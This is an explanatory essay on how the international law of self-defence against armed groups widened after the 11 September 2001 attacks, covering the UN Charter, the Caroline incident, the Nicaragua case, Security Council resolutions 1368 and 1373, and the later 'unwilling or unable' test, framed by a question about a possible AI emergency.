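# The widening of self-defence after 9/11 and what it suggests about an AI emergency

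## What did the law on self-defence require before September 2001?

Self-defence is the main legal ground on which a state may use armed force in another country without the permission of the United Nations Security Council. On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, an armed Islamist group with bases in Afghanistan, killed almost 3,000 people in the United States, and within weeks the US government claimed a right to respond with force in Afghanistan. Other governments quickly accepted a narrow form of that claim. Some states later made wider claims against other groups in other countries, and governments and lawyers still disagree about those. The episode is one of the clearest modern cases of the law on force shifting after a shock. It bears on whether governments that see an urgent danger in artificial intelligence could claim a similar widening and win acceptance for it. The answer depends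 first on what the rules were before the attacks.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

The basic rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty to which almost every state belongs. It bars members from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The rule governs relations between states and does not mention non-state actors, which are armed groups, companies and other bodies that are not states or part of one. A government that bombs an armed group inside another country still needs a justification, because the bombs fall on that country's territory.

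One possible justification is a decision of the Security Council. Under *Chapter VII* of the United Nations Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as sanctions, or take military action if those would be inadequate. The drafters expected members to place troops at the Council's disposal by special agreement. No state has concluded such an agreement, and the Council has instead authorised willing states to act on its behalf. Such a decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

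Self-defence, the other justification, needs no Security Council vote. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. Collective self-defence means that other states may help the victim. The right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace, and a state that exercises it must report to the Council immediately. These reports, known as Article 51 letters, are the main record of what states have claimed the law allows.

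Lawyers add two conditions, necessity and proportionality, that do not appear in the text of Article 51. Necessity means that no adequate peaceful means could end the danger. Proportionality limits the response to what defence requires. Together they separate self-defence from armed reprisal, which is force used to punish an attack that is already over. In its 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, the UN General Assembly affirmed a duty to refrain from armed reprisals. Self-defence and reprisal are hard to tell apart when a government strikes after one terrorist attack and says that it is preventing the next, and much state practice before 2001 was of this kind.

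### How the law changes, and why this rule resists it

The ban and the right of self-defence also exist in customary international law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do. A customary rule exists only where states generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires or permits it. Lawyers call this belief *opinio juris*. Warships that regularly salute one another out of courtesy create no legal duty, because nobody thinks that the law requires the salute.

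In *The Use of Force in Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019), O'Connell, Tams and Tladi argue three different positions on what these requirements mean for force against armed groups. Dire Tladi, who defends a restrictive reading of self-defence, relies on conclusions that the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, drafted in 2018. Under these conclusions, practice must be sufficiently widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission considered but left out a provision giving extra weight to the practice of "specially affected" states. The most obvious candidates for that weight would have been the states that most often use force abroad. Silence counts as acceptance only where a state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

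Evidence of *opinio juris* can come from votes as well as from conduct. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, used such evidence in 1986 in a case Nicaragua had brought against the United States. A reservation to the US acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction kept the judges from applying the Charter itself, so they had to decide whether custom contained the same ban on force. They found that it did. States had consented to General Assembly texts such as the declaration of 1970, and the Court inferred from this, "with all due caution", that they accepted the rule as law in its own right and were not just repeating their treaty promise.

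A government that wants a wider right of self-defence can therefore argue either that custom has changed or that the later conduct of UN members shows how they now understand Article 51. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the rules for interpreting treaties, allows such conduct to be considered where it establishes the agreement of the parties. Tladi takes this to mean all the parties, so open objection by other members would defeat the argument from conduct. The test for custom is looser, because a practice can be general without being unanimous. But a wider customary right would not obviously excuse a breach of Article 2(4), which binds the same states separately, by treaty.

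The ban's legal rank makes it even harder to change. Most international lawyers class it as a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, which no state may depart from and only a later norm of the same rank can modify. In 1966 the International Law Commission called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of such a norm. The International Court of Justice quoted that phrase twenty years later, though lawyers still argue over whether the court was adopting the view or only reporting it. Two states cannot agree to set a peremptory norm aside between themselves, and a few powerful states cannot replace one by repeatedly breaching it.

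It is less clear whether this rank also fixes the limits of self-defence, and the three scholars disagree. Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that later practice cannot widen the exception at the expense of a peremptory ban. Christian Tams considers the rank irrelevant to the question. Tladi thinks the answer depends on how much of the law is peremptory. If only the ban is, self-defence must be read strictly. If the whole "law of the Charter" on force is, to use the Commission's phrase, then self-defence is part of the peremptory rule and the rank does not determine its limits. The broader reading seems better, since states accepted the ban and its exceptions together. It also helps to explain how governments behave. They seldom ask for a new exception. In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa and Southern Rhodesia claimed a right of "hot pursuit" of guerrillas into neighbouring countries, but other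 states showed little enthusiasm for the claim and it has since disappeared. Governments now describe nearly every strike on a group abroad as self-defence, and the argument is about what "armed attack" means.

### The Caroline

Supporters of a wide right of self-defence often cite an incident on the Niagara River that predates the Charter. In December 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the river, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was supplying them. A British force crossed to the American shore at night, seized the ship, set it on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the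 force used had to stay within the limits of that necessity. Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, argued in 1842 that the raid had met this standard, and the two governments took the dispute no further.

This correspondence is the usual source for the conditions of necessity and proportionality, and BinIdris (2015), in a doctoral thesis on necessity and terrorism, examines how the two developed from it. Writers also cite Webster for anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an imminent attack, because he describes a danger that is about to strike. The incident matters most for the events of 2001 because the men on Navy Island were private rebels. Britain did not attribute their attacks to the US government, and Webster did not object on that ground. Some lawyers infer that both governments thought self-defence was available against a non-state actor on the soil of a state that had not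 itself attacked.

Tladi rejects the inference because international law in 1837 did not forbid states to go to war, so there was no rule for self-defence to be an exception to. On this view, Ashburton was making a political appeal to a powerful neighbour. One exchange between two governments also does not amount to a general practice, and custom from the 1840s could have changed several times since. The history supports much of this argument. In *Banning War*, Forcese describes self-defence in that period as a political excuse for force that would have been fully legal if the state had escalated it to war. He writes that Webster's formula rose to its present standing in the early twentieth century, as states began to outlaw war. In another chapter, *The Merits of the Case*, he notes one modern historian's conclusion that the raid hardly met Webster's test.

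Webster's formula is still useful. Green's *Docking the Caroline* compared it with the practice and *opinio juris* of modern states and concluded that it does not by itself represent current custom but remains an extremely useful tool for understanding that custom. States have used Webster's language so often that it frames the debate over imminence, but the Caroline incident cannot show what the Charter permits against armed groups.

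### Sending armed bands and supplying them

The UN Charter does not define "armed attack", and the difficult cases during the Cold War involved one state helping guerrillas to fight another. The General Assembly addressed this problem in its *Definition of Aggression*, adopted in December 1974. Article 3 lists acts of aggression, beginning with invasion and bombardment. Paragraph (g) adds the "sending by or on behalf of a State" of armed bands, irregulars or mercenaries whose acts are as grave as the others listed, or the state's "substantial involvement therein".

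The word "sending" was a compromise. *Definition of Aggression* (Wilmshurst, 2008), an introductory note for the UN's legal library, reports that paragraph (g) was one of the main obstacles to consensus, and that delegations overcame it by dropping earlier proposals to cover organising and supporting such groups as well. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, find it significant that even the governments that wanted a broad definition accepted that only attacks with direct support from a state could amount to aggression.

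The International Court of Justice decided a case on this distinction twelve years later. During the 1980s the United States armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. It accused Nicaragua of arming rebels in El Salvador and defended its own conduct as collective self-defence, chiefly of El Salvador. The Court therefore had to decide whether arming another state's rebels counts as attacking that state.

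The judges first distinguished the gravest uses of force, which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. They accepted paragraph (g) as a statement of customary law. A state that sends armed bands across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it one, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. Providing rebels with weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, so it does not give the injured state a right to respond in self-defence. It may still be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention in another state's affairs, and the injured state may hold the supplier responsible.

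This meant that a state could break the law by sheltering terrorists without giving the victim a right to respond with force. The 1970 declaration, on which the Court relied for its examples of less grave force, forbids a state to acquiesce in organised activities on its territory directed towards terrorist acts elsewhere. A government that let a terrorist group train on its territory therefore broke international law but, on the Court's reasoning, did not by that alone commit an armed attack. To show that it had, the victim had to satisfy the test of attribution, under which the law treats a non-state actor's conduct as the conduct of a state. Brunnée and Toope read the judgment as requiring the state's effective control over the armed operation. They also note that the Court interpreted "substantial involvement" very narrowly.

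The Court also held that, in collective self-defence, the victim must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help; an ally cannot decide this on its behalf. Under customary law, failing to report to the Security Council does not make force unlawful, but it may indicate that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The Court expressed no view on imminent attacks, since neither side had raised the issue.

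Judge Robert Jennings dissented on the central point. The Charter's original scheme, in which the UN would send forces to help victims, had never come into effect, and he thought it dangerous to define self-defence so strictly that states could neither respond to force nor expect anyone else to. The majority had held that the customary ban on force does not depend on the Charter's provisions for collective security. That answers the legal argument, because if the ban weakened whenever the Security Council was deadlocked, any permanent member could weaken it with its veto. But it does not help a state facing guerrillas with foreign weapons and bases, and such states went on using force.

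### Strikes on armed groups, from Lebanon to Afghanistan

In the 1970s, Israel became the first state to argue that it could defend itself inside another country, in this case Lebanon, that was unwilling or unable to stop cross-border attacks. The "unwilling or unable" test developed from this phrase later, during the war in Syria. The Security Council denounced the Israeli interventions, and many states rejected them. In March 1978, for example, after Israel invaded southern Lebanon in response to a Palestinian attack, the Council called on it to withdraw. But according to Brunnée and Toope, the critics gave a variety of reasons, none of which concerned the attackers' status as non-state actors. The condemnations therefore show that states thought Israel had acted unlawfully, but are much weaker evidence that states thought a non-state actor could never commit an armed attack.

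The clearest rejection came in 1985, after Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis, about 2,000 kilometres from Israel. The raid, on 1 October, came days after gunmen had killed three Israelis in Cyprus. Israel argued that Tunisia had knowingly let the organisation operate from its territory. In resolution 573, the Security Council condemned the raid as an "act of armed aggression" against Tunisia, by fourteen votes to none. The United States abstained, and its ambassador supported the general principle that a state under continuing terrorist attack may use appropriate force against further attacks.

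Six months later the United States acted on the principle. On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers killed three people, two of them US servicemen. On 15 April the United States bombed targets in Tripoli and Benghazi, and reported the strikes under Article 51 as a defence against future attacks. It said the Libyan government had ordered the discotheque bombing, so its claim did not depend on a new theory about private groups. Critics asked whether one bomb could amount to an armed attack, and whether the strikes were really a reprisal. Nine members of the Council voted to condemn the strikes, but Britain, France and the United States vetoed the resolution. That November the General Assembly condemned the attack on Libya by 79 votes to 28, with 33 abstentions, a far narrower margin than in the vote against Israel over Tunis.

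Brunnée and Toope recount that by the 1990s the United States had moved from arguing for looser tests of state involvement to arguing that a host state's failure to stop a group could be enough to justify self-defence. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On 20 August US cruise missiles struck the group's camps in Afghanistan and a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that Washington linked to chemical weapons. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States cited Article 51 and stressed that it had repeatedly tried to persuade Sudan and the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, to shut down the group's activities.

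The response was unlike the one to the Tunis raid. Britain and several other allies supported the strikes. Russia criticised them, and the Arab League condemned the attack on Sudan but was much more restrained about the one on Afghanistan. Sudan asked the Council to investigate the plant, but the Council took no action. The evidence that the plant produced weapons was thin, and governments objected more to that strike than to the better-supported one on Afghanistan. Few explained their view of the law.

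States other than Israel and the United States also sent forces across borders in pursuit of rebels in these years. Tams lists raids by Senegal into Guinea-Bissau and by Thailand into Myanmar, among others. Such raids are weak evidence of *opinio juris* unless the state explained its action in legal terms and other states responded to the explanation.

### The position on 10 September 2001

A state that suffered an armed attack by another state could defend itself, alone or with help it had requested, within the limits of necessity and proportionality. The same applied if the other state had sent an armed band and the band's attack was grave enough. No government seriously disputed either rule. The Security Council had condemned Israel's bombing of Tunisia, which hosted an organisation that Israel held responsible for attacks. In 1981 it had also condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak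 reactor, which was aimed at a future danger. Governments that used force did not openly defend armed reprisal, so they presented even strikes that looked punitive as defence against the next attack.

The law was less certain on attacks by a group acting without a state's backing. The dominant view was that self-defence required a state's involvement in the attack, and Tladi points out that even Tams, who now takes the opposite position, accepts that this used to be so. The International Court's reasoning supported this view, as did the structure of the Charter, since an exception to a ban on force between states would naturally concern force between states. But Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack, and the Nicaragua case had concerned rebels backed by a government, so the Court had not needed to rule on a group that could mount a major attack by itself. States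 also had not agreed on whether force was lawful against an imminent attack, or on how much support for a group would expose its host state to force in self-defence. The United States had already claimed self-defence against al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in 1998, and the Security Council had neither endorsed nor condemned the claim.

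## What did the Security Council and other states accept in September and October 2001?

The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, 26 days after the attacks. By then the Security Council had twice affirmed the right of self-defence, and the members of two regional defence treaties had declared that their treaties covered the attacks. Nobody had explicitly told the United States that it could use force in Afghanistan, and it had not asked the Council for permission. To determine what other governments accepted, lawyers have to compare the texts adopted before the war with what governments did once it began.

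### Resolution 1368

The Council met at noon on 12 September and adjourned 42 minutes later. Its members unanimously adopted resolution 1368, breaking with tradition by standing to do so. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, 'in Strongest Terms', Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001) includes the full text of the resolution and a summary of the speeches.

The preamble to a Council resolution gives the Council's reasons and general views, and the numbered operative paragraphs contain what it decides, demands or recommends. In the preamble to resolution 1368, the Council recognised "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence in accordance with the Charter". The operative paragraphs do not mention self-defence. There the Council condemned the attacks and declared them, "like any act of international terrorism", a threat to international peace and security. It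 called on all states to bring the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors to justice, and warned that anyone "aiding, supporting or harbouring" them would be held accountable. It also expressed its readiness to take "all necessary steps" in response.

The resolution refers to "terrorist attacks" but never to an "armed attack", the condition Article 51 sets for self-defence. The Council had been more explicit when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. In resolution 661, it affirmed the right of self-defence "in response to the armed attack by Iraq against Kuwait", as quoted in *The War in Afghanistan* (Terry, 2011), which argues that the 2001 war was unlawful.

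No speaker mentions self-defence in the published summary of the meeting. Nobody had yet established who was responsible, and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, condemned those who had planned the attack, "whoever they may be". The American delegate, James Cunningham, said that his country would make no distinction between the terrorists and those who harboured them. Jean-David Levitte of France spoke of action against those who "aided or protected" terrorists, but also wanted the Council to play a significant role. The meeting is good evidence that governments expected and would tolerate a strong response, but it shows little about how they viewed attacks by non-state actors.

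### NATO and the Organization of American States

On the same day, the members of NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, agreed in the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2001) that Article 5 of their founding treaty would cover the attacks if they were found to have been "directed from abroad". They did not require that a state had directed them. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each must assist the victim in exercise of the right of self-defence recognised in Article 51 of the Charter.

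NATO had never invoked the article before, and its drafters had not written it with such a case in mind. *The Right of Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (Morgan, 2020), a doctoral thesis that defends such a right, quotes a 1949 US Senate committee report on the treaty. The committee understood "armed attack" to mean an attack by one state on another, and expressly excluded incidents created by "irresponsible groups or individuals".

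On 2 October Frank Taylor, the US coordinator for counter-terrorism, briefed the NATO allies on the investigation. According to NATO (2001), his information clearly showed that the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, which Osama bin Laden led and the Taliban protected. The alliance then confirmed that Article 5 applied. This decision is stronger evidence of a legal view about armed groups than resolution 1368 is, because the governments that made it knew who had attacked.

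The Organization of American States (OAS), which brings together countries of the western hemisphere, had meanwhile turned to the Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact of 1947. Brazil led the effort, according to Rodgers's Voice of America report, *LatAm / Rio Treaty* (2001). The treaty was harder to apply than NATO's because it refers to an "armed attack by any State", but foreign ministers applied it anyway. In the OAS's *Terrorist Threat to the Americas* (2001), adopted on 21 September, they recalled the inherent right of self-defence, treated the attacks as attacks on all American states and promised "effective reciprocal assistance". Morgan infers that these governments no longer thought of self-defence as a matter between states only. That may be so, but the help they promised was largely police work, such as capturing and extraditing suspects, so they could endorse the treaty's use without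 deciding whether to fight in Afghanistan.

Australia and the United States also invoked their defence treaty with New Zealand. The European Union's leaders met on 21 September and declared that "a riposte by the US is legitimate". They added that the response should be targeted and could extend to states that supported or harboured terrorists.

### Resolution 1373

On the night of 28 September, in a meeting that lasted three minutes, the Council adopted resolution 1373, again unanimously. The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001) gives the text, which is much longer than that of resolution 1368 and has a different purpose. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered every state to take measures against terrorism, covering money, safe havens, border controls and criminal law. Self-defence again appears only in the preamble, where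 the Council reaffirmed the right "as reiterated in resolution 1368". The preamble also repeats the General Assembly's 1970 rule against supporting or tolerating terrorism directed at other states.

Terry argues convincingly that the two resolutions did not authorise the war. Some lawyers argued that together they did, explicitly or by implication, because Council members knew by late September that the United States was preparing to strike Afghanistan, and had affirmed both the right of self-defence and the need to combat terrorism "by all means". Terry replies that the Council has never authorised force in a preamble and that it writes clearly when it wants to authorise force, as it did in resolution 678, on Kuwait, which authorised states "to use all necessary means". Neither resolution of September 2001 contains anything similar, and neither names Afghanistan, the Taliban or al-Qaeda.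 The "all necessary steps" in resolution 1368 are steps the Council offered to take itself.

One paragraph of resolution 1373 orders states to "take the necessary steps to prevent the commission of terrorist acts". The example that follows is early warning through the exchange of information, and the surrounding paragraphs deal with recruitment, asylum and prosecution, so the phrase could cover a bombing campaign only if read out of context. Britain and the United States never relied on this paragraph. They told the Council that they were acting in self-defence, for which they needed no authorisation.

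### What did the Council recognise?

Even if the Council did not authorise the war, its references to self-defence might show what its members thought the law allowed. Morgan argues that they recognised a right to defend against al-Qaeda itself, whatever Afghanistan's part in the attacks. She relies heavily on the timing of resolution 1368, which the Council adopted before the United States had made its demands of the Taliban and while the regime's role was unclear. Council members, she reasons, could not have been assuming that Afghanistan was legally responsible. She adds that Article 51 and both regional treaties require an armed attack, so governments that invoked them must have believed that one had occurred.

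The argument from timing has a weakness, however. If nobody knew on 12 September who was behind the attacks, the Council also had no reason to decide whether an attack by a private group would trigger the right of self-defence. Its members may have affirmed a right against whoever proved to be responsible and left the legal conditions for later. NATO's decision of 2 October avoids this problem, but the allies had by then heard that the Taliban protected al-Qaeda, so they did not have to consider a group that operated without a government's help.

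Other lawyers think that the resolutions lowered the threshold of attribution. On this view, an armed attack must still come from a state, but a state is responsible for a terrorist group's attack if it has supported the group, even passively. In *From Al-Qaida in 2001 to ISIL in 2015*, a study of the Council's decisions on terrorism, Alvarez-Jimenez concludes that the Council began to develop such a standard in 1998 and applied it to the attacks of 2001. There is some evidence for this in the resolutions themselves. In resolution 1368 the Council threatened to hold those who harboured the attackers accountable, and in resolution 1373 it prohibited "any form of support, active or passive". If this standard had governed the Nicaragua case, a country might well have been entitled to use force in self-defence against a state that armed rebels there.

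But a government can be accountable for sheltering terrorists without their attacks being treated as its own, a distinction the International Court drew in 1986. Neither resolution states a new rule of attribution. Morgan also points out that the United States never claimed al-Qaeda had acted on Afghanistan's behalf, and that the Taliban denied bin Laden was capable of the attacks.

Terry thinks the references to self-defence changed nothing. A right that exists "in accordance with the Charter" is no wider than the Charter makes it, and in his view the Charter requires a state's involvement. He cites the scholars Tom Ruys and Sten Verhoeven, who see the absence of the words "armed attack" as a sign that the Council hesitated to accept self-defence against private groups. Terry also denies that the Council has the judicial power to interpret or change a treaty, so even a clear endorsement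 would not have settled the matter.

This reading gives the references to self-defence very little purpose. The Council didn't need to mention self-defence in a resolution about terrorism, yet it did so twice in just over two weeks. Some critics at the time thought the references mattered. Alain Pellet, a French professor and member of the International Law Commission, published an article in *Le Monde* on 17 September that became the first part of Pellet and Pellet, in *The Aftermath of September 11*. He understood the Council to have accepted that the attacks justified self-defence, and objected that this was an "extremely wide interpretation" that hardly fitted Article 51. He also warned against treating a bare mention of self-defence as unlimited permission to use force against unspecified enemies, and thought that states should return to the Council for approval of any use of force.

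The Council most likely meant to keep self-defence available to the United States without agreeing on why it was available. A more precise text would have required fifteen governments to settle within a day a question that had divided lawyers for decades. The resolutions make it hard to argue that the Council considered a forcible response unlawful simply because the attackers were terrorists. They do not show how much state support for the attackers, if any, the Council thought the law required for self-defence.

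### The letters of 7 October

The US government had to be more specific once it used force. It had demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and dismantle its training camps, and the Taliban had not complied. On the day the strikes began, the American ambassador, John Negroponte, notified the Council under Article 51 in *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001).

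Negroponte described the events of 11 September as "armed attacks", the term that the Council had avoided. He wrote that al-Qaeda had played "a central role" in them and that the Taliban regime supported the group. He said the regime's decision to let al-Qaeda use Afghan territory as a base had "made possible" both the attacks and the continuing threat, and that it had refused to change its policy despite every effort by the United States and others. The strikes would therefore hit Taliban military installations as well as terrorist camps. The letter gives a death toll of more than 5,000, an early figure that proved far too high.

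Negroponte wrote that the purpose of the strikes was "to prevent and deter further attacks". This mattered because the attacks of 11 September were already over, and force that only punished them would have been an armed reprisal. In the passages that Terry quotes from its letter, Britain likewise said that its forces were acting "to avert the continuing threat of attacks from the same source", and that the action was directed against al-Qaeda and the regime "that is supporting it". Neither letter cites resolution 1368 or 1373.

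In their letters, Britain and the United States made a claim about a group that had carried out an exceptionally grave attack and threatened more, and a regime that had chosen to host the group, was helping it and had rejected demands to stop. Their complaint that the Taliban had refused to change its policy somewhat resembles the "unwilling" half of the unwilling or unable test. But that test would allow a state to use force even in a country whose government gave the group no help and only failed to stop it. Britain and the United States did not claim such a right in 2001, so other governments had no occasion to accept one.

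However, one sentence in Negroponte's letter was much broader. After noting that the inquiry was at an early stage, he wrote that self-defence might require "further actions with respect to other organizations and other States", without naming any. According to RFE/RL (2001), a broadcaster funded by the US government, he later told reporters that one would not want to limit oneself "in any particular way" when it came to the inherent right of self-defence.

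Annan said the sentence had caused "some anxiety among the membership" and that he had asked about it himself, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. US officials assured him that it did not predict any particular action and that they were keeping their options open. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian ambassador, linked the sentence to the unfinished investigation and suggested waiting for the result, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *U.S. explains attacks as self-defense to U.N* (2001). These cautious reactions to a reservation that did not yet apply to anyone cannot count as consent to later strikes in other countries.

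### How other governments reacted to the war

Council members met the British and American ambassadors privately on 8 October. Richard Ryan of Ireland, the Council's president that month, then read out a statement. The United Nations' *Press Statement on Terrorist Threats by Security Council President* (2001) records that members "took note" of the two letters and were "appreciative of the presentation". RFE/RL reported that the Council had accepted the American justification, and quoted Ryan as telling journalists that its unanimity was "absolutely maintained". The written statement is more guarded than RFE/RL's headline, and, as Alvarez-Jimenez explains, a statement to the press is not a decision of the Council. Still, no member used the occasion to call the strikes unlawful, whereas the Council had condemned Israel's raid on Tunis in 1985.

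Support outside the Council was broad. NATO (2001) announced on 8 October that its ambassadors had expressed "full support". Morgan lists letters to the Council from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Poland and the United Kingdom, all claiming collective self-defence, although some came weeks or months later. China, Egypt, Mexico and Russia announced support for the campaign. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Uzbekistan and others opened their airspace or bases. By the US government's count, more than 70 states pledged military or intelligence help.

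The letters are the most useful of these for establishing *opinio juris*, because the states that sent them gave a legal reason for what they did. A state may promise intelligence or permit overflights only out of sympathy, or to stay on good terms with Washington.

Morgan finds that only Iraq directly challenged the legality of the American response. Other governments opposed the war without making much of a legal case. Iran's leaders condemned the bombing. The Organisation of the Islamic Conference, which represented more than fifty states with large Muslim populations, met in Qatar on 10 October. Its members voiced concern about civilian deaths in Afghanistan and rejected any attack on another Arab or Muslim state in the name of fighting terrorism. They did not condemn the Afghan campaign, so their objection, like the anxiety at the UN, concerned a possible wider war.

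There was little protest, partly because of the scale of the attacks. The dead included citizens of dozens of other countries, and nobody could plausibly call the attacks too minor to count as an armed attack. Even Terry, who thinks an armed attack must come from a state, agrees they were grave enough to qualify.

The Council had also been making demands of the Taliban for two years, following the embassy bombings of 1998. Resolutions 1267 (1999) and 1333 (2000), which Pellet and Pellet quote, required the regime to hand over bin Laden, stop sheltering and training terrorists, and close the camps. The United States could therefore present its complaint as one the Council already shared, and argue that peaceful means had failed. Few states that face attacks from abroad can point to a similar record of Council demands.

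The Taliban had almost no diplomatic support. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had ever recognised it as Afghanistan's government, and the last two broke off relations in September. Afghanistan's UN seat belonged to a rival government that was fighting the Taliban and so had strong reason to welcome the bombing of the Taliban. By contrast, when Israel bombed Tunis, Tunisia's government complained to the Security Council, which condemned the attack.

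Finally, the early commitments made it harder for governments to object. Members of the European Union, NATO and the Rio Treaty had declared their solidarity before the first strike, and any of them that later called the strikes illegal would have had to explain what that declaration had meant. Some governments also had their own reasons to want a firm line against terrorism. Lavrov told the Council on 12 September that Russia knew terrorism very well.

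The weight to give other states' silence depends on which of these reasons mattered most. Morgan treats the silence as acceptance of the legal claim, because the occasion was important enough to call for a response. Christine Gray, an authority on the law on the use of force, is more cautious and suggests that the episode may have been a "one-off" response, based on the Council's affirmation and near-universal acceptance. Morgan objects that this would let states approve an illegal use of force by political agreement, and notes that widely shared reliance on a new right is one way customary law develops.

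She is right that the episode counts as state practice, and some lawyers thought it created a new custom within days. But a precedent supports only similar claims, and most of the reasons for the silence were particular to this case. A government that said nothing in October 2001 could later object, without contradicting itself, to force against a weaker group or in a country whose government had done nothing to help the attackers.

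### Binding duties for every state

Resolution 1373 also did something new that had little to do with force. It imposed duties on all states, concerning terrorism in general, with no end date. Lawyers call this Council legislation, because the duties resemble those in a statute more than an order addressed to one offender. Until then, the Council had normally used Chapter VII to deal with a particular state, group or crisis. Its sanctions against the Taliban, for example, accompanied specific demands and were to end if the Taliban met them.

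The strictest paragraphs, which begin with "Decides that all States shall" or a close variant, require states to make the financing of terrorism a crime and freeze terrorists' assets without delay. States must also deny safe haven to terrorists, prevent them from using national territory to attack other countries, treat terrorist acts as serious crimes and help with one another's investigations. Other paragraphs, which begin with "Calls upon", urge states to exchange intelligence, check asylum seekers and join anti-terrorism treaties. The Council set up a committee of all its members to monitor implementation and asked every state to report within 90 days. It did not define terrorism, so each government supplied its own definition, and some later used that freedom to restrict rights at home.

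On 9 October, eleven days after the vote, Britain made *The Terrorism (United Nations Measures) (Overseas Territories) Order 2001* (2001) to apply the new measures in its overseas territories. India welcomed the resolution as a "positive step" in the Embassy of India's *Press Release issued on UN Security Council Resolution on International Terrorism* (2001). In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Implementation of Legal Instruments on Terrorism* (2001), Annan recalled praising the Council for acting so swiftly "to enshrine in law" the first steps against terrorism.

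Whether the Council may legislate in this way is disputed, because states normally take on new obligations by agreeing to them. Many of the financing duties came from a treaty that the General Assembly had adopted in December 1999 but that too few states had ratified for it to enter into force. The Council made much of the treaty's content immediately binding on all states, while still calling on them to join the treaty.

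Supporters of the power rely on the text of the Charter. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter lets the Council identify threats to the peace, and the measures short of force that it lists are only examples. It does not expressly limit the Council to threats from one country or of one kind. Terry denies that the Council can rewrite a treaty but accepts that it has wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace.

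Opponents answer that the drafters wanted a body that could respond to emergencies, and gave no UN organ a general power to make law. Even the General Assembly, where every member has a vote, can usually only make recommendations. In 2001 the UN had 189 members, so fifteen governments, five of them with a veto, were deciding for 174 others. Unlike an order that deals with one crisis and loses its purpose when the crisis ends, these duties continue until the Council repeals them, and any permanent member can veto the repeal.

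The objection grew stronger in April 2004, when the Council used the same method in resolution 1540 to require all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. India, which had welcomed resolution 1373, expressed concern that the Council was taking on legislative powers, but the Council adopted the resolution unanimously. Governments have generally complied with the duties in both resolutions. This suggests that most of them accept the method at least in exceptional cases, but it does not show that they accept a general power to legislate.

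Sheltering terrorists already broke international law, and on 28 September 2001 Resolution 1373 made it a violation of a binding Council decision as well. The Council assigned its committee to monitor compliance but kept enforcement for itself. A state that believed its neighbour was violating the resolution could complain to the Council, but had no right under the resolution to enforce it with its own army.

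## How did the claim grow into the "unwilling or unable" test in Syria?

In October 2001 the United States justified bombing Afghanistan partly by the Taliban's support for al-Qaeda. By 2014 another armed group, Islamic State, had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq, and the United States began bombing it in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The United States could not accuse the Syrian government of helping Islamic State, because the Syrian army was fighting the group. The US ambassador instead relied on the "unwilling or unable" test. Under this test, a state may use force against a group in another country without that country's consent if its government will not or cannot stop the group's attacks.

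Brunnée and Toope describe this as a move from attribution to necessity. Under the older approach, self-defence depended on attributing the group's attacks to the territorial state, the state the group operated from. If that state had only failed to stop the group, the victim could take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but could not use force. Under the "unwilling or unable" test, the group's violence itself counts as the armed attack. The territorial state's conduct matters only to whether the victim needs to use force there, and a government that has done its best may still be judged unable to stop the group.

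### What the International Court decided in 2004 and 2005

Between the wars in Afghanistan and Syria, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) twice came close to ruling on the issue. The first time, the UN General Assembly had asked it about the barrier Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. Israel said it was defending itself against Palestinian attacks, and cited resolutions 1368 and 1373. The ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 9 July 2004* (2004) held that Article 51 was not relevant, because no foreign state was responsible for the attacks and the threat came from territory that Israel itself controlled.

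The judges said Article 51 recognises self-defence in the case of an "armed attack by one State against another State". Taken literally, those words exclude private groups. JUSTICE, a lawyers' association journal that argues Israel's case, calls the passage ambiguous, with some reason. The Court distinguished Israel's situation from the one behind the 2001 resolutions because the threat came from inside territory under Israeli control. It would hardly have needed that distinction if an attack by a private group could never trigger Article 51. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected to the distinction. In a passage that JUSTICE quotes, she said she could not see why a state should be unable to protect its civilians "at home" just because it occupied the land the attackers came from.

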